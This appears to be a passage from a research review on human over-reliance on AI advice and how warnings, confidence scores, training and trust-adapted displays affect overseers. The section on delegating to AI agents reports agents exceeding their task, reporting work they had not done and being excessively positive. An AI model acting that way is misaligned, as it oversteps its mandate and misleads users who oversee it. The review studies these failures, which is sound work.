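An experimenter could test whether absurdity itself does harm by giving one group of trainees absurd pairs and another group pairs with just as many errors, but of a kind a person might make. Both groups would then accept or reject outputs on hard cases unrelated to the lesson, once right after the course and again after several dozen ordinary cases with feedback. If the group that saw absurd pairs rejected more correct outputs than the other group but caught no more wrong ones, its distrust would have spread too far. The second test would show whether that distrust lasts.

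## Experiments with warnings, confidence scores and other ways to curb over-reliance

A course built on inconsistent pairs takes work to prepare and may lower trust too far, so it should work better than simpler measures, such as adding a one-line warning, showing how sure the model is, or making people think before they see its answer. None of the experiments below trained people on inconsistent pairs, but most measured separately how people treated right and wrong advice, so they provide a rough benchmark for such a course.

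### Three changes to a language model's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 US adults two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was deliberately wrong about half the time.

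One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the recommendation.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it. The d′ values were calculated from the published rates.

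| What people saw | Logic: right advice followed | Logic: wrong advice followed | Logic: d′ | Jars: right advice followed | Jars: wrong advice followed | Jars: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

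All three changes reduced over-reliance on the logic questions, but people who saw highlighted words or implicit answers also followed right advice less often, though these drops were not significant. On the jar questions, people who saw the implicit answer followed right and wrong advice equally often. Some probably didn't think the recommendation was worth the arithmetic needed to work it out.

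Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice that they followed. This ratio rose significantly only for the disclaimer on logic questions, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The ratio can also rise when people merely become more cautious. In the first section's example, the imaginary overseer who merely lost trust would have raised her ratio from 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 to 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 without getting any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

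With the disclaimer, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice on logic questions, so it did more than make them cautious. But each d′ for the logic questions has a standard error of about 0.2, and this result was the best of six comparisons. The disclaimer left d′ unchanged on the jars. Perhaps a reminder to verify helps when people can reread an argument, but not when they would have to count hidden beans. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears every time.

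None of the changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have gotten 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

### General warnings about a model

Peters and Visser had argued that healthy distrust could curb over-reliance, and Peters later tested whether an instruction can produce it. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice. Some sorted coloured shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was normally right 90% of the time, but in the middle of the session its accuracy fell in steps to 45%.

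Everyone learned that the supposed AI was good but made some errors. One group, the sceptical group, also read that people can often spot such errors by intuition, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The study measured task performance with d′, which here is how well people told the two kinds of image apart. Correct advice raised d′ by 1.5 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the sceptical group, a small but statistically credible difference. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 and 0.64 respectively, a difference that may be due to chance.

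The sceptical instruction slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and did not clearly protect people from bad advice. People who received it agreed with the AI 77% of the time, compared with 78% in the neutral group. Even people who want to be careful need some way to recognise errors, and the instruction gave them nothing but intuition to rely on.

A more specific warning can change behaviour more, though not necessarily for the better. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more without feedback.

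The researchers ran this experiment twice, with 126 people each time. The second time, they told people beforehand whether the AI's confidence was too low, accurate or too high, and gave them feedback during practice.

| AI's average confidence | Disclosure and feedback | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Did not switch to the AI's right answer | Accuracy gained from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
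| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The fourth column seems to include photographs on which people already agreed with the AI, which would explain why it is so high. People scored 65% alone, so they probably disagreed at first with about 35% of the AI's right answers. If so, people with the overconfident AI rejected about 23% of this useful advice without the disclosure and 44% with it. With the disclosure, they also accepted wrong advice less often. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly.

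With the disclosure, 74% of people recognised that the overconfident AI was overconfident, compared with 26% without it. But the disclosure also lowered people's trust in the AI's predictions, from an average of 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the predictions were as accurate as before.

The results for the underconfident AI show distrust spreading even more clearly. Learning that an AI is more accurate than its confidence scores suggest should make people follow it more. People understood the disclosure, but their trust in the predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and they did not follow significantly more of the right advice. A trainee who sees an inconsistent pair might make a similar mistake and treat one flaw as evidence that the whole model is bad.

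This experiment resembles a training course more closely than the others in this section, because people first learned about a flaw and then judged new cases without feedback. However, Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the first or second experiment. The disclosure also always came with feedback, so either could have caused the difference.

### Confidence scores on each case

Li randomly assigned people to groups within each experiment, and comparisons between those groups suggest that accurate confidence scores help. Without the disclosure, people whose AI gave accurate scores were as likely to adopt right answers as people whose AI was overconfident, but they adopted far fewer wrong ones (28% against 41%). Compared with people whose AI was underconfident, they adopted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. In both comparisons, accurate scores helped people tell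 right answers from wrong ones instead of just making them more or less cautious.

A newer trial reports a larger benefit, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. A label counted as calibrated if a right answer had high confidence or a wrong answer had low confidence, and as miscalibrated if the reverse was true. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones.

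Everyone saw both kinds of label in the same fixed order, so the trial did not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. A well-calibrated AI that is 90% sure is still wrong one time in ten, and that one case would count as miscalibrated in this trial. The 20-point gain therefore comes from cases where the label pointed towards the right decision, and an overseer cannot pick out those cases in advance.

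People in the trial responded strongly to confidence labels. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for rejecting right advice of 0.53 when the label was high and 5.96 when it was low. A similar ratio for accepting wrong advice was 0.46 with a high label and 0.14 with a low one. High-confidence labels made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, than low-confidence labels did. Such labels help people tell right advice from wrong only if the AI is right more often when it expresses high confidence.

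### Making people think before they follow

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Their task was to look at a photo of a meal and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

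Among 199 participants, the forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, which is a problem if the overseers who most need help are those who don't enjoy it.

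However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions, so at least part of the effect was general caution. It suggests that forcing makes following the AI take more effort, so people do it less, whether or not the AI is right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

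Deciding first gives the overseer an answer to compare with the model's, but when the two disagree, she still has to work out which one is wrong. Deciding first is therefore not enough by itself. The people in the experiments by Bo, Li and Fregosi all answered before seeing the advice, and those in Bo's control group still switched to 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions.

### Responding to a person's current trust

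A warning that helps someone who trusts a model too much could harm someone who trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore changed what people saw according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. After every problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

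In the first experiment, the AI's assistance did not change with the doctors' trust, and their trust ratings were related to both kinds of mistake. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. Among people with high trust, the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task and the AI's calibration. Showing such reasons on every problem worked less well. A ten-second pause also helped people with high trust, but telling people with low trust that "the AI is thinking" did not help.

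Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but the last one used a real language model and came close to showing people its inconsistency live. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered each science question ten times. The advice was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that answer. When a person's trust was high, they saw the reasoning from a run that had chosen the other answer, if there was one. When trust was low, they saw reasoning for the most common answer.

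| When trust was low or high | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected (low trust only) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted (high trust only) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The last row suggests that people were better at telling right advice from wrong with the adapted display. If the two error rates add up to 83.5%, people followed right advice 16.5 points more often than wrong advice. With the adapted display, this gap grew to 31.8 points. Getting distrustful people to accept more advice and trusting people to accept less would explain only a small part of that increase, because the gap varies very little with acceptance rates in the middle of the range.

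The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from seeing the model disagree with itself, since people with low trust saw only supporting reasons, and both groups seem to have seen the confidence score. Another obstacle is that the method needs a trust rating after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their best estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings (about 0.5).

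### Why information about the particular case matters

The interventions that helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice mostly gave them information about the specific case they were judging. General warnings mostly changed how much advice people followed, or had little effect.

| Intervention | Information about the particular case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | None, but it encourages checking | Possibly better discrimination on logic, only lower acceptance on jars |
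| Highlighted words | Some, but hard to interpret | No clear improvement in discrimination |
| Implicit answer | None beyond the reasoning | Less over-reliance, but no discrimination on jars |
| Sceptical instruction | None | Slightly less benefit from right advice |
| Disclosure of overconfidence | None | Lower acceptance of right and wrong advice |
| Accurate confidence scores | Yes | Better discrimination |
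| Cognitive forcing | Only what the person works out | Less over-reliance, at some cost to useful reliance |
| Reasons adapted to trust | Yes | Probably better discrimination |

This makes sense because a general warning gives an overseer the same reason to doubt every output. It can move her cut-off for accepting outputs, but it can't directly improve her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which d′ measures. For that, she needs evidence that differs between right and wrong outputs. A warning can still help indirectly if it leads her to look for such evidence, which may be what the disclaimer did on the logic questions.

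The results with highlighted words show that case-specific information is not enough if it has little to do with correctness. A language model can assign a low probability to a word because several other words would fit equally well. Bo and colleagues also had GPT-4o write arguments for wrong answers, so the probabilities it gave to words may not have reflected whether the answer was right. People didn't learn how the highlighting worked, which probably made it less useful.

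### Inconsistent pairs before work and during it

An inconsistent pair shown before work usually serves as a general warning. From the rotated melanoma, a trainee learns that the classifier can contradict itself, but not whether it would do so on the next lesion, so the effect could easily resemble that of Li's disclosure. A pair is more useful if she learns from it to recognise a type of image the classifier handles badly, such as blurred photographs. She can then identify the specific cases that call for caution by noticing blur, as people may have done with traffic lights after Mozannar's lessons.

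If software reruns or slightly alters each new input and shows whether the answer changes, overseers learn something about that particular case. To give an idea of how useful this is, the table applies Rosenfeld's earlier figures for one vision model (91% right when its answer never changed, about 69% otherwise) to 1,000 questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changed | 391 | 39 |
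| Answer changed at least once | 396 | 174 |

An overseer who accepted only the stable answers would accept 50% of the model's right answers and 18% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.90. This is well above the 0.26 for people who saw plain advice on Bo's logic questions, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The warning would flag 82% of the model's errors without the overseer having to recognise anything in the image.

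She should check the unstable answers rather than simply reject them. Rejecting them would give her only 565 correct decisions (391 acceptances and 174 rejections), compared with 787 if she accepted everything. Checking them is better than accepting everything if she can get more than 69% of those questions right herself. She would still have to check 570 questions out of 1,000, because the test used many different alterations and counted a single changed answer as instability. Fewer alterations, or a rule that requires several changes, would flag fewer questions but probably miss more errors.

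People may not use a live warning this well. Those who read conflicting passages in Lee's experiment became less willing to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. The warning also misses errors that a model makes consistently, and people could start to treat a stable answer as proof that the model is right.

A short course could use pairs of contradictory answers from the model to teach overseers what the live warning means. Trainees could practise on flagged answers that are right and unflagged answers that are wrong, and learn how often each occurs. An experiment could compare people who get the course, the live warning, both or neither, and measure how often each group accepts right and wrong advice.

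## Trained operators and professionals in simulators, clinics and everyday use

Most people in the experiments so far had met the AI only minutes before and had little besides intuition to check it with. Overseers at work usually know the job and can consult other evidence, such as instrument readings or a patient's history. This makes distrust less harmful, because a trained operator who doubts the model can find out whether its answer is right, whereas a crowdworker often has no choice but to reject it.

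### How a simulator records checking

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied such operators with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within range. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid called AFIRA raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps to take. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

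AFIRA is not a modern AI model, and the researchers decided in advance when it would fail. The operator can check its diagnoses against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, so the software records what she consulted. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings that an operator should look at to verify it, and calculated

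verification score = relevant readings consulted ÷ all relevant readings.

An operator who looks at two of four relevant readings scores 0.5, and one who accepts a diagnosis without looking at any scores zero, even if the diagnosis is right. Researchers call this lack of checking complacency.

But an operator can score below 1 without being careless. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis from those that were merely useful. With practice, their participants skipped more of the useful readings but still consulted over 90% of the necessary ones, which is a sensible way to save effort.

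An operator in the simulator can make both errors associated with automation bias. She makes an omission error if AFIRA raises no alarm and she doesn't notice the fault before a reading passes the outer limit of its target range. She makes a commission error if AFIRA displays a wrong diagnosis and she orders the repair it recommends.

### Meeting failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether operators become more careful after meeting failures in training. The 24 engineering students in the study first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without help. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid called AFIRA, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA then failed to report two of the ten training faults for half of the students, and handled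 all ten correctly for the rest. The students wrote down every fault they noticed and received feedback, so nobody could overlook the two misses.

Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The results cover 23 students, because one had not followed the instructions.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in training |
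|---|---|---|
| Clicks for information per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone evidently did little. The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, a convincing gap even for a small experiment (p < 0.01). But students who had only been warned caught up as soon as AFIRA had missed one fault on the job. The failures in training therefore seem to have spared the other students one error, which may be well worth the trouble if that error would be a missed melanoma.

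The lesson did not carry over to AFIRA's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups consulted about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the diagnoses. When AFIRA then gave a wrong diagnosis, 17 of the 23 students ordered the wrong repair, in nearly equal shares from the two groups. This comparison is weak, because by then the students who had only been warned had also seen AFIRA fail to report two faults. It is still striking that so many students accepted a wrong diagnosis so soon after those failures. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had consulted 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't.

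Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which AFIRA failed during training by giving wrong diagnoses. Participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. In each experiment, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

Keller and Rice had found the opposite with their two gauges, where a bad aid lowered people's reliance on a good one. The Berlin students had spent hours learning what AFIRA does, which may have helped them keep its functions apart. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest spread of distrust. If the result holds, trainees in a course built on inconsistent pairs who see a classifier contradict itself on blurred photographs might keep their trust in it elsewhere, but they would learn nothing about its other weaknesses. Bahner and colleagues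 recommend that training include failures of every function.

In these experiments, as in such a course, people saw errors in training and then worked on new cases. But the errors were ordinary. To create an inconsistent pair, the researchers would have had to show two faults with the same readings but different diagnoses.

### Trust recovers while checking continues

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulator in 2010 with 88 engineering students. For half of them, AFIRA's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

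| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen AFIRA fail before | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Had seen one wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure seems to have prevented most of the later errors. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because only 11 people made an error and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05.

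Trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But over the two-hour session, students who had seen that failure consulted 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. This is close to what a course for overseers should achieve. These students could act on their caution by checking the readings, whereas people in Dhuliawala's betting game could act on their lasting caution only by betting less, which cost them money.

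The reported results of both experiments omit how often operators rejected correct diagnoses, so d′ cannot be calculated. General distrust probably does little harm in AutoCAMS anyway. According to Manzey and colleagues, the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so an operator who distrusts every diagnosis but checks it against the readings will still accept the correct ones. A programmer who can run tests on an AI's code is in a similar position, but a dermatologist looking at a photograph has no decisive evidence without a biopsy.

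Reichenbach and colleagues expected people to grow careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but 5 of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with 6 of 44 after 5 correct ones. Two hours may be too short to see this effect. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits usually develop over months or years in real jobs.

### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

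Some operators accepted wrong diagnoses even though they had looked at all the evidence against them. Manzey and colleagues first noticed this in an experiment with 56 students, most of whom worked with one of three versions of AFIRA. When AFIRA first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 people followed it, and 11 of them had clicked on every necessary reading. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not.

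The researchers looked into this with the 88 students described above, whose results they reported again in the 2012 paper. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had accepted it:

- 6 had not consulted all the necessary readings
- 4 had consulted them all but could not correctly report what they had seen
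- 1 knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Because the questions came after the decision, some of these students may have read the number correctly and then misremembered it. But only 4 of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble.

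An overseer who has learned to reword a question and ask the model again could make the same mistake by glancing at the second answer, expecting it to match the first, and missing the difference. A course could make this less likely by having trainees write down the second answer before they decide. It should also keep the check quick. The 56 students in the experiment checked simple faults almost completely but skipped more steps when a check required them to intervene in the system, especially if they had the most automated version of AFIRA.

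### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey worked on both the review and the experiments, and two years later he and his colleagues suggested that experiencing automation failures may be an effective countermeasure.

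The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two students out of 44 still accepted a wrong diagnosis after seeing an earlier wrong one, and two out of 11 still overlooked a fault the aid had missed after seeing such faults in training. The review also attributes complacency to competition for the operator's attention, which a lesson about the aid's weaknesses would not remove. It adds that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits the simulator results, since practice with an aid that always works gives people no reason to check it.

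The later work indicates that telling people an aid can fail has little effect, while letting them experience a failure makes them more careful about checking the function that failed for at least a couple of hours. The evidence comes from a few small experiments in one simulator. Nobody has shown that the benefit lasts through months of routine work, or that seeing a failure on a classroom screen has the same effect as having to deal with one.

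### Doctors using AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had already completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

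| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the second group gave the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

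The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. There was no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. There was also no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may reflect the help the second group missed on three cases rather than harm from the errors.

Other trials don't establish how large that help would have been. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources. If good advice adds so little, most of the gap in Pakistan must come from harm. But the paper also cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had AI training, as the doctors in Pakistan had.

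Experience in the medical task may protect people better than general knowledge about AI. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

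| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A radiologist who gave an incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion may have followed the suggestion or made a different mistake. So when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group followed it in at most 80.2% of ratings, and the most experienced group in at most 54.5%. Using these limits gives the lowest possible d′.

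The most and least experienced groups differed in accuracy by less than 3 points when the AI's suggestions were right and by 26 points when they were wrong. Experience therefore helped almost entirely with catching the AI's errors, presumably because experienced radiologists could read the mammogram well enough to notice a conflict. Even they missed more than half of the errors. All three groups also rejected good advice, giving an incorrect rating about 18% to 20% of the time when the suggestion was right. If the same rates applied to all 40 mammograms, the least experienced group would have been right on about 62% of them, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion.

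Unlike the failures in the Berlin training, the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists reason to be less careful. An experimenter could replace two of those suggestions with obvious errors and test whether radiologists then catch more of the later errors without rejecting more good suggestions.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer experiment, also found a strong effect of experience. Twenty radiology residents at two stages of training assessed breast-imaging cases with a language model's risk estimates. More advanced training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but the residents read descriptions instead of images, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

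These studies show that professionals have room to improve, but none of them used inconsistent pairs or taught doctors where a particular model fails. The closest thing to a test of such teaching among professionals is the small experiment described earlier, in which therapists explored a map of similar patients.

### People who delegate work to AI agents

Many people now give whole tasks to AI agents, which plan and carry out the steps themselves, and then have to judge work they didn't watch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked whether failures discourage these users from delegating. They used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, making changes nobody asked for or reporting work the agent had not done. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five of these failures. They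 said whether they had experienced each one, and rated on five-point scales how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how willing they would be to delegate afterwards.

In the 187 of 365 cases where people had experienced the failure, they were 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating than people who thought the failure plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated it 0.60 points less serious. At first sight, this is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

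Mittal and colleagues connect the result with research on risky choices, which found that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. People who have lived through a failure may also know how to deal with it. After an agent made changes beyond its task, one participant discarded them, redid the work and began to inspect every change directly "rather than trusting the agent's summary", but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. This resembles the combination of trust and healthy distrust that Peters and Visser describe, in which a person keeps using a system but checks it carefully. In general, people who had experienced a failure more often proposed checking the work themselves or giving clearer instructions, while people who had only imagined it more often proposed restricting what the agent may do.

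The result may instead reflect who was recruited. The researchers chose frequent users, who rated how often they used agents at 4.73 out of 5 on average, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to be included. The survey therefore cannot show whether failures make people more tolerant or whether tolerant people are more likely to keep using agents. Participants also rated what they would do in a written scenario, which may differ from what they do with their own work.

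Participants' memories were also an unreliable guide to the failures they had experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example of a failure before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned an agent being excessively positive, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about this failure said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted was unrelated to how often they recognised it in a scenario (correlation of −0.06).

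People also cannot report failures they never noticed, which may partly explain why those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, by 0.48 points. This limitation is serious because participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to spot. An overseer who continues to delegate may have learned to manage an agent's failures, or may have missed the worst of them.

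The survey is only distantly related to training on inconsistent pairs, because none of its 23 kinds of failure involves different answers to nearly identical requests and nobody received any training. Still, it suggests that trainers should ask people to deal with a failure, as the Berlin students had to, because people who had only read about a failure were more easily put off.

### What European law requires and what courses exist

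Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply each system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

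These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring
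- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Technical standards could specify what providers must do in practice, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. A standard for oversight should probably require more than a notice about automation bias, since a warning alone helped Bahner's students so little.

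Health organisations are also starting to consider how to prepare reviewers. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

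There seems to be no public account of an organisation that trains its reviewers on inconsistent pairs. An organisation that wanted to try could use the Berlin method and record which evidence reviewers open before they accept an output. Weeks after the course, it could add a few outputs with known errors to the reviewers' normal work, with safeguards so that no error reaches a patient or customer. It would also have to count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject.
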